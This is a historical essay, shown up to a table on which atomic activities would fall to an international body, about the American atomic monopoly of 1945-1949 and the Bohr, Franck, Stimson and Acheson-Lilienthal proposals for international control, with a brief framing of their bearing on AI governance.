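# What a State Owes Others When It Alone Holds a Decisive Technology: The 1946 Plans for International Control of Atomic Energy and Their Bearing on AI

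## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly began in July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During that time, only the United States had a weapon that allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city. In June 1946, the American government offered to end the monopoly by placing atomic energy under an international authority, a policy then called international control. The Soviet Union, a wartime ally that had become a rival, responded with its own plan. More than three years of talks at the United Nations produced no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the episode rare because influential people inside the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

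### Making an atomic bomb

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough of the right material is packed closely enough, this chain reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second. General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he named uranium-235 and plutonium as the two materials that could be used in a bomb, and estimated that one bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. In the 1940s both materials were usually called fissionable material.

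Both are hard to obtain. More than 99 percent of the uranium in ore is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their weight, a process called enrichment. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more often than the heavier ones. Each pass gains very little, so the plant needed over five million barriers, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

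Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so engineers make it in a reactor, a machine that runs a chain reaction in uranium slowly and under control. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium after a few days. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can separate it from the used fuel, though the fuel is by then dangerously radioactive. The United States made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs.

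The main obstacle to building a bomb was producing the fissile material. Scientists in several countries knew by 1939 that a bomb was possible in theory, and one laboratory could work out a design, but making a few kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of enriched uranium required a whole industry. Houghton reports that the chemical company DuPont worked with 10,000 to 15,000 other firms to finish Hanford on time, and the barrier plant at Oak Ridge alone required 12,000 construction drawings.

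This is also why plans for international control dealt so much with mines and factories. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress, lists the principles that President Harry Truman set out in October 1945. Two of them are that the first steps in producing fissionable material are the same for a power station as for a bomb, and that the only suitable raw materials in nature are uranium and thorium, another heavy metal. Rich ores of both are rare, but poor ores are found all over the world.

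### What the monopoly consisted of

The American government's own experts took stock of what the country held in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive. The report lists stockpiles, the plants that made the ingredients and the bombs, a large body of skilled people, the know-how that comes only from making the weapons, considerable supplies of raw material, and broad theoretical knowledge of the field. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the consultants who did most of the drafting.

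The United States held raw materials, theory and some of the know-how jointly with Britain and Canada, which had joined in the wartime work. It did not share the bombs or, for the most part, the plants.

Lilienthal's group of consultants treated knowledge and physical facilities as two separate monopolies, and the monopoly in knowledge was much weaker. The US government had already published the basic science in the Smyth report in August 1945. The consultants thought that giving a rival the remaining theory might save it a year or so, or no significant time at all, because a production programme would take many years in any case. But the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The United States offered to share control of atomic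 energy that same summer, and Wu suggests that the law may have made other countries doubt the offer.

The United States guarded the number of its bombs more closely than any of the physics. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, complained in a 1949 speech that almost nobody knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The official count, which covers the whole monopoly, is in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Higher figures still circulate, including those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics. The Department's numbers are the ones to use because they come from the government's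 own records.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Total explosive power, megatons of TNT | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, when it offered to place atomic energy under international control. Under that offer, it would mainly have given up its lead in plants and trained people, which enabled it to increase its stockpile to 170 bombs by 1949.

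The bombs also mattered to Washington because the army was shrinking. By April 1946, Wu writes, it had discharged nearly 7 million people, and many Americans looked to the bomb to make up for the missing troops. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet side easier to deal with at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that it did not.

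### How long officials expected it to last

Almost every official who recorded a view agreed that the monopoly would end, but they disagreed about when. The timing affected the value of an agreement, because a government that expects to keep its monopoly for twenty years has far less reason to hurry or make concessions than one that expects to keep it for four.

The shortest estimate came first. Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, and James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, put the question to the heads of the companies that had built the plants. Houghton gives their answers from the minutes:

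- The president of DuPont thought that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, and he was assuming that it already had the basic plans.
- The president of Westinghouse allowed nine months for a pilot plant using magnets to separate uranium, if captured Germans helped, and at least three years to bring it into full operation.
- A vice president of Union Carbide said ten years for a barrier plant without American knowledge, five of them for the barrier alone.

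The committee believed the United States had a lead of three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. According to a memorandum in the State Department's files, the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the work gave Stimson estimates of four to twenty years. Lilienthal's consultants wrote in 1946 that it was generally admitted the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

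Groves gave the longest estimate, saying in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. One of his two reasons was the weakness of Soviet industry. Before the June meeting he had telephoned a senior DuPont official, who told him that even with the exact blueprints the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". Groves was still making this argument in a June 1948 magazine article, where he claimed that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade to build a bomb even if it had received the complete Manhattan Project plans on the day Japan surrendered.

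Groves's other reason was the supply of uranium ore. *Combined Development Trust* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes the Anglo-American buying organisation he set up during the war as an effort to control the world market in uranium. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the countries in the Trust controlled 97 percent of output from the producing countries. He wrote that Soviet ores were far inferior and that the Soviet Union probably could not use them unless it completely disregarded the cost. That condition is the weak point of the whole estimate, because a government that had just watched a rival destroy two cities might well disregard the cost. Groves also conceded in the letter that total control of the world's uranium was impossible.

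Truman stated in the first of his October 1945 principles that no nation can long keep a monopoly of atomic weapons, yet Houghton writes that Truman privately thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. American intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Some accounts, including Wu's, give 23 September, the day Truman announced it. Counted from the American test, Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was almost exact, and even the low end of the consultants' range was more than a year too long. Houghton writes elsewhere that the discovery shocked American intelligence. He attributes Groves's error to mirror-imaging, meaning that Groves assumed the Soviets would have to repeat each American step in the American way,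 and so did not account for what their spies could bring them.

### The United Nations, the veto and the Atomic Energy Commission

The United Nations, which was meant to bring the monopoly to an orderly end, was only months old. Fifty states signed its Charter at San Francisco in June 1945. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, then had eleven members. Five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) were permanent, and each could block any decision of substance by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

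In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They said they were willing to share the basic science with all nations but would withhold the industrial know-how until safeguards existed. When Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December, he found the Soviet side surprisingly ready to agree, provided the commission answered to the Security Council on matters of security. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that this condition mattered because most members of the Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, while in the Council the Soviet Union could block anything it disliked.

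The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, or UNAEC, on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. It consisted of one representative from each state on the Security Council, plus Canada. Its task was to make proposals under four heads:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy, so that states would use it only for peaceful purposes
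- the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments
- safeguards, including inspection, to protect states that kept the rules against those that broke them

The UNAEC could only propose plans, which then needed the Security Council's approval and the consent of the states they would bind. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could therefore have a plan imposed on it by being outvoted in the commission.

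### Dates, 1944 to 1949

Zaidi and Dafoe supply most of these dates, and Wu those of 1948 and of the end of the talks.

- **July to August 1944:** The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control.
- **18 September 1944:** Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the idea of informing the world. The record of their talk survives as an enclosure to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.
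- **16 July 1945:** The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **11 September 1945:** Stimson sent Truman his proposal on atomic bombs and relations with Russia, the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*.
- **27 October 1945:** Truman, speaking in New York, said that the United States held the bomb as a sacred trust.
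- **27 December 1945:** The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers announced their agreement on a United Nations commission.
- **24 January 1946:** The General Assembly created the UNAEC.
- **March 1946:** Acheson's committee completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.
- **14 June 1946:** Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his delegate to the UNAEC, presented the American proposal, the Baruch Plan.
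- **19 June 1946:** The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented the Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan.
- **End of December 1946:** The UNAEC voted for the American plan by ten to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.
- **7 May 1948:** The UNAEC reported a stalemate.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
- **November 1949:** The negotiators suspended the talks.

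### The questions

The American monopoly raises three questions. The first is what a state owes others when it alone holds a decisive technology, and so whether the United States was obliged to make an offer in 1946, and if so, a better one than it made. Truman's word "trust" suggests that he thought it owed other states something, but doesn't settle what. The second is why the American offer failed, and in particular whether different terms could have saved it. The third is what a state should offer others if it again gets ahead of them all in a technology they fear, as may happen with artificial intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the 1940s with AI in mind, and they warn that the likeness is partial, since private firms do most of the work on AI, knowledge of it is far more widely spread, and compliance looks harder to check.

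## Proposals to inform the Soviet Union first: Bohr, Franck and Stimson, 1944 to 1945

The least a state can do for others when it alone has a new weapon is tell them that it has one. In 1944 and 1945 several people inside the American bomb project urged their government to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb before Moscow asked, and if possible before the United States used it. They disagreed about how much to tell and what to ask for in return.

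### Bohr and the Hyde Park decision

Niels Bohr learned of the bomb project in the autumn of 1943, when he escaped from occupied Denmark to England and the British government told him about it. He came to think that the danger could bring the wartime allies closer, because every state would face it and so have a new reason to cooperate. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, quoted the memorandum of 3 July 1944 in which he had argued this. Unless states agreed in good time on how to control the new materials, he wrote, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He expected other governments to welcome an approach and accept far-reaching controls, as long as they could share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He wanted the allies to consult early, while they were still fighting on the same side.

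In a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945, Bohr wrote that production would soon get easier, until any nation with great industrial resources could make atomic weapons. To rule out secret preparations, he argued, every country would have to give full access to its scientific discoveries and open every major technical enterprise, including military ones, to international control. Bohr wanted the United States to speak first, but the openness he would then have asked of every country would have changed the Soviet Union far more than the United States.

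According to an essay in *The New York Review of Books*, Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was quite certain that, as things stood, the alliance with the Soviet Union would not last once the war ended.

Bohr put his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August, as Zaidi and Dafoe record. Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the Supreme Court, had pressed Roosevelt to see him. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), which Vannevar Bush wrote after seeing the president on 22 September, records that Roosevelt was worried about security and wanted to know whether people on the project trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had heard of the work. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told Roosevelt and Bush about Bohr's visit to Churchill. Bush concluded that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then have the British and Americans control it and use it to keep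 the peace, though Bohr had written nearly the opposite that summer.

By then Roosevelt and Churchill had met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state, and rejected the idea of informing the world. They also agreed that their countries should go on collaborating fully after the war, for both commercial and military ends. The third paragraph of their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) The Americans who ran the project did not share this suspicion. After meeting General Groves on 23 September, Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

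Churchill had a case for secrecy. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes his fear that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the weapon for "international blackmail", and his hope that a British-American monopoly would secure the peace after the war. He had also obtained, in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, a mutual promise that neither government would reveal information about the bomb to third parties without the other's consent. Even a president who agreed with Bohr would therefore have needed British permission to tell Stalin.

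Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park record to any of his advisers. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it. Truman therefore inherited a policy of secrecy towards the Soviet Union without knowing that Roosevelt and Churchill had put it in writing.

### Bush and Conant's memorandum

Bush guessed what had happened, and in a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 25 September, he told James Conant that Roosevelt evidently thought he could join with Churchill to keep the subject secret "and presumably to control the peace of the world". Bush feared that this would drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash, "say 20 years from now". He thought there would be much less danger of a secret race if all countries freely exchanged their science.

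Bush had just told Stimson the same thing. Stimson doubted that he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to get to the bottom of the subject, but he thought they should try anyway, if only to complete the record. Bush and Conant sent Stimson their memorandum on 30 September 1944. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) lists the memorandum's themes, including the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race, and the possibility of hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the ones the project was building. Bush and Conant proposed free exchange of all scientific information under an international body, with unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. This was close to what Bohr wanted, although Bush had misunderstood Bohr a week before.

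Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt, but Bush kept working on the idea. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012) reproduces a letter he wrote to Conant in October 1944 about controlling biological weapons, a subject the two men could discuss more openly and hoped to use as a trial run for rules on the bomb.

### The Franck Report

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, took up the question the following spring, when the bomb was nearly ready. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the laboratory's staff on what Stimson's advisers had been discussing. Seven of the staff, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report nine days later. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) addressed how the United States should first reveal the bomb to the world.

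The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep itself safe by acting alone. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because Russian scientists already understood the basic facts. Cornering the uranium supply would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some. Building more and better bombs than anyone else would not protect the country from a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared falling behind might be more tempted to strike first. The remaining option was international agreement. Franck's committee thought that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent one, since no government wanted to see its cities destroyed.

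The manner of the first use therefore mattered a great deal. The committee argued that if the United States secretly prepared the bomb and dropped it on Japan without warning, it would find it very hard to persuade others that it sincerely wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, and an offer to renounce the weapon if others joined in supervising it. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The committee also suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore or track every pound of it, and said that nobody should accept a "paper agreement" without inspection.

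The Franck Report also argued that if international control was impossible, the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as it could. An early use or demonstration would only start the arms race sooner, while delay would widen the American lead. The committee expected a new production method to give the country a substantial stockpile in five to six years, and it expected rivals without proof that the bomb worked to enter the race reluctantly. It therefore opposed surprise use whether or not control was possible, but favoured telling the world only if agreement was within reach. It also admitted that waiting might fail, because Congress might stop funding the work, the news might leak, or the secrecy itself might breed distrust.

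Later events partly support the committee. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet programme, much as the Chicago scientists had predicted. But its use did not make negotiation impossible, since the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations commission four months later.

In June, the Interim Committee officially recommended a milder form of disclosure. At the urging of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and other scientists, it advised Truman to tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It added that he might suggest later talks on making the weapon an aid to peace. On 24 July, at the Potsdam Conference near Berlin, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force, but said nothing about talks.

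### Stimson's change of mind

Stimson thought about the bomb and the Soviet Union for longer than any other senior official, and he changed his mind more than once. On 25 April 1945 he told the new president that sharing the weapon would become a primary question in foreign relations. He also wrote in that paper, *Memo of Discussion with Truman* (1945), that American leadership in developing the weapon had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us". Burr reports from Stimson's diary that by mid-May he was telling a colleague that the United States held a "royal straight flush" against Moscow.

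In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam on 21 July 1945, Stimson doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery under any system of control until Russia put into effect a constitution that protected individual liberty. He suggested exploring how the American head start and Russia's wish to take part could help bring that change about. He reasoned that a control body must be able to inspect, and he did not see how one could work in a state run through secret police.

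Seven weeks later Stimson dropped the condition. In the letter he sent to Truman with his memorandum of 11 September, he still called a change in the Russian attitude to liberty important, but he was now convinced that the Soviets would resent any demand for it, making an agreement less likely. He expected liberalisation to come slowly, but faster through cooperation on the bomb than through pressure.

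In his memorandum, Stimson first considered how the monopoly looked to the Soviets. They could see that many people regarded the bomb as an offset to Soviet power in Europe, and that Britain was already a partner. If the United States left them out of the partnership, he wrote, they would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", and he had seen evidence that they might have begun already.

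Stimson warned that if Washington went on negotiating about other things with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and try harder to build a bomb. If they built one in that spirit, they would be much less likely to sign the kind of covenant that both sides might desperately need. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he believed that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He thought an early approach was the smaller risk because the Soviets would get a bomb in any case, and the state of relations between the two countries at that point mattered more than the timing.

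His offer had three parts:

- The United States would stop improving and making bombs, if Russia and Britain agreed to do the same.
- It would impound the bombs it had, if all three agreed that none would use one in war without the consent of the others.
- The three might also share the benefits of future commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

Stimson cared most about how the United States approached the Soviets. He wanted it to take the proposal directly to Moscow after talking with the British, and to make it "peculiarly the proposal of the United States". He did not think the Soviets would take a conference of many small nations seriously. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations.

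These terms did not require the United States to hand over the design of a bomb or of a production plant. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson at the War Department, made this point in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, his note supporting the plan. But Stimson's wording had made the plan easy to misread. He wrote of inviting the Soviets "into the partnership" and, in his covering letter, of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia".

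The larger gap in Stimson's memorandum was verification. Bohr, Bush and Conant, and the Chicago scientists had all insisted that each side be able to check that the other was keeping its word. The memorandum included no inspection, so the United States would have stopped work on a promise that the Soviets had stopped too. In September Stimson still had the worry about police states that he had raised in July, but he no longer asked for a remedy.

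### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Truman put the plan to his cabinet on Stimson's last day in office. According to the Truman Library's brief notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Secretary of the Treasury, replied that if the country gave away this information it should, to be consistent, give away all its "war gadgets", and asked whether it would give everything and receive nothing. The Attorney General wanted to "carry a big stick". Truman pointed out that they were discussing scientific, not industrial, knowledge.

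Stimson's plan was mainly to halt production, impound the bombs and approach Moscow directly, but none of this appears in the notes. The cabinet had argued about whether to give away a secret, which he had not proposed.

The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, but the notes suggest somewhat more support. Six speakers said plainly that they agreed with Stimson, three sided against him, and others wanted to wait, one of them for six months. It is hard to tell how much the six were agreeing to, given what they had been discussing.

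Newspapers made the confusion worse, and the public never got to consider Stimson's actual terms. A dispatch from New York the next day, carried by the N.Z. Press Association as *Atomic Bomb Secret*, reported that the cabinet had considered a proposal by Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. Polls in late September found that about 70 percent of the public, and more than 90 percent of the congressmen questioned, objected to sharing atomic secrets.

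### From a direct approach to a United Nations commission

Truman told Stimson that he agreed on the need to take Russia into American confidence, but on 3 October he told Congress that he would talk first to Britain and Canada. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone. A Washington newspaper made the same argument as Stimson, predicting that the Russians would take this as pressure and work on a bomb "with redoubled energy", and TASS, the Soviet news agency, relayed the prediction to Moscow.

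Secretary of State Byrnes did not want to negotiate. At the London conference in September, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference had achieved little. His best argument was that inspection would be difficult. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Patterson said on 23 October that Stimson's memorandum included a right of visitation, which it does not. Byrnes then said that American representatives could barely move about in Romania and Bulgaria, which were under Soviet influence, and that he expected far worse in Russia itself. He said he had put this to Oppenheimer, who finally admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

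In early November, with the British and Canadian prime ministers about to arrive, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed stages, meaning a fixed order in which each side opens up or gives something up:

1. All nations open their research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. They exchange practical information, for instance on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system.
3. They agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

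This repaired the main fault in Stimson's plan, since no country would have to give up weapons on trust. But the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage, and Byrnes asked what it should do with them in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Supplementing Memorandum of November 5*, suggested that once talks had gone far enough, the United States could announce that it would stop turning new material into bombs, store the material as bars, and invite inspectors to check once an inspection system existed. They called this "partial proof of our good will". It would have been an early case of self-binding, in which the stronger party limits its own options so that others can believe its promises. The United States would have given up little, since it could still have made the bars into bombs after a period of preparation. It did not take the step, and its stockpile kept growing.

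Truman, Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada adopted the substance of Bush's plan in their declaration of 15 November. They proposed a United Nations commission that would take up information, safeguards and disarmament in successive stages. Stimson had warned against sending the matter to such a body, but doing so suited Byrnes because he could avoid dealing directly with the Soviets on the substance.

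When the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda. The Department of Energy's account mentions only one Soviet condition, about the Security Council, which Byrnes accepted. The order of the stages became the main dispute when the commission began work in 1946. The three Western governments had put safeguards before disarmament, and Gromyko asked for the reverse.

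### If Stalin already knew

According to the Department of Energy, Stalin was already well aware of the bomb through espionage when Truman hinted about it at Potsdam, though Truman did not know this. The message that Bohr and the Interim Committee wanted to send would have told Stalin little.

The Soviet Union had started its own bomb programme during the war, so an early word from Roosevelt could not have prevented the race from starting. This seriously weakens the case for telling Stalin. It weakens the case for secrecy just as much, because secrecy was failing to hide the project from the one ally it excluded. Roosevelt and Churchill gained very little from their silence, and it made the Soviet Union suspicious.

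Disclosure could still have removed one reason for Stalin to distrust his allies, since he could see that two of them were sharing the work with each other and hiding it from him. It would also have let the Americans ask for something in return and see how Moscow responded. John Snyder, who wanted delay at the September cabinet meeting, suggested using the matter to find out how far the United States could depend on other nations to cooperate. If the Soviets were going to refuse to admit inspectors, it would have been useful to know that in 1944.

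I would guess that Stalin would have refused.

Soviet diplomats were rejecting all outside control by late 1946, but that was after Hiroshima and a year of open distrust, and both Stimson's theory and Byrnes's predict that refusal. Telling the Soviet Union about the bomb could have earned some goodwill only before August 1945, when the whole world learned of it. The United States could still have tested Soviet intentions that autumn, and in October Oppenheimer told Byrnes that someone should have approached Stalin a month earlier.

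## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report: common ownership of dangerous activities

By January 1946 the United States had agreed to bring the control of atomic energy before a United Nations commission, but it had no plan to propose. On 7 January Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to start on one. Its other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". The committee widened this instruction at its first meeting because its members decided that they could not work out safeguards without an overall plan, and that the other delegates would expect the American delegate to bring one.

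On 23 January they appointed five consultants to do the job. David Lilienthal led the group. Robert Oppenheimer was its only physicist and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the lead technical adviser. The other three were senior executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the official text of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, that they had worked on the problem almost full-time for more than seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and from 25 February met nearly every day. They had expected only to list several options with the strengths and limits of each, but by 16 March they had agreed unanimously on one, which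 they offered as "a place to begin". The State Department published the report on 28 March, and Byrnes wrote in the foreword that it was a basis for discussion and not a statement of policy.

The consultants did not ask whether the United States ought to give up its monopoly. They started from the commitment that Truman had already made with Britain and Canada in November 1945, and asked what kind of control would work. Atomic Archive reproduces the six tests they set for any plan. It had to:

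1. cut the job of enforcement down to a manageable size
2. give clear danger signals, early enough for other countries to act alone or together
3. leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure if the plan collapsed
4. develop the benefits of atomic energy as well as police its dangers
5. adapt as the technology changed
6. reduce rivalry between nations over the dangerous work

The demand for early warning shaped most of the plan, but the part other governments had most reason to dislike came from the demand that the United States stay relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

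### Why inspection alone would fail

In 1946 the consultants began with the obvious plan, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, with inspectors to catch anyone who cheated. They gave it up for reasons that were more political than technical, according to the background chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive.

Producing nuclear power and building a bomb begin with the same steps. If a treaty allows one and forbids the other, an inspector in an enrichment plant must judge what the owner intends to do with the product. Other countries then have to rely on the owner's word, and few will feel safe doing so, because a secretly built bomb can be used without warning.

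Inspectors would also have had too much to watch. The consultants concluded that no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to control every stage from ore to weapon, along every route to a bomb. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one barrier plant of the kind at Oak Ridge. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

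The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that able people would not want to work only as inspectors. Its chapter on peaceful uses, which Atomic Archive reproduces, compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition in the United States. The report also argued that an inspection-only agency would fall behind in knowledge, because in a new field the people who run the plants learn things that visitors do not. A government that meant to cheat would also hide the discoveries that made cheating possible.

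The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty. If every country runs its own plants, each has to wonder what its neighbours are doing with theirs, and that suspicion gives it a reason to start a secret programme.

The argument about rivalry is stronger than the argument about numbers. Three hundred inspectors is a tiny force compared with an army, and in 1946 the world had hardly any plants to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspecting plants that states own, so most governments later accepted roughly the arrangement that the consultants had ruled out.

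Wu reports that Conant and Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, also feared that the consultants had played down inspection too much, and that Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. McCloy suggested that the plan might be a way to change Russia's closed society, which had been Stimson's hope in July 1945. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not believe that talks about atomic energy could settle the basic quarrel with Moscow. Lilienthal agreed to some changes, but the text still played down inspection.

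### Making the act itself illegal

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If an international body were the only lawful owner of uranium mines, any national mine would be illegal, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. In the chapter on rivalry, also from Atomic Archive, the consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light" in itself. They applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. If only the international body could build these reactors, a government's starting to build one would be a warning, even if the government said it only wanted electricity.

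The plan works only if every bomb needs some scarce material. For Barnard and colleagues that material was uranium, because thorium can be turned into an explosive only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Complete control of uranium would therefore be enough in principle, but they included thorium in case some uranium escaped control. Rich ores were rare, which limited the area to be searched. If atomic energy could be had from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be vastly harder.

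The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on the science not changing for "the next decade or two". It did not expect anyone in the foreseeable future to find a way to release energy on earth by joining light atoms, as the sun does. The United States did so in 1952 with a hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so this mistake would not have wrecked the scheme.

The report's assumptions about geology were less sound. According to Wu, Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's staff, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium, and mining executives warned of trouble over wages and foreign managers. Some countries also obtained uranium as a by-product of other mining that mattered to their economies, and were unlikely to hand over those mines. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

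### Which activities fell on which side

The consultants chose to give the international body only the dangerous activities in atomic energy. They thought a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and would breed, to a lesser degree, the same irritation and deceit that they expected from mass inspection. In the chapter on safe and dangerous activities, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. An activity could be dangerous even if a country would need several others to make a bomb, which is why they included mining.

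| Activity | Who could carry it out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International body only | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | International body only | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | International body only | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | International body only | Turns material into weapons |
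| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | States, companies, universities | No military value |
| Small research reactors | States and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Power reactors running on treated fuel that is unsuitable for bombs | States and private bodies, under licence and supervision | Diverting the fuel would take two or three years |

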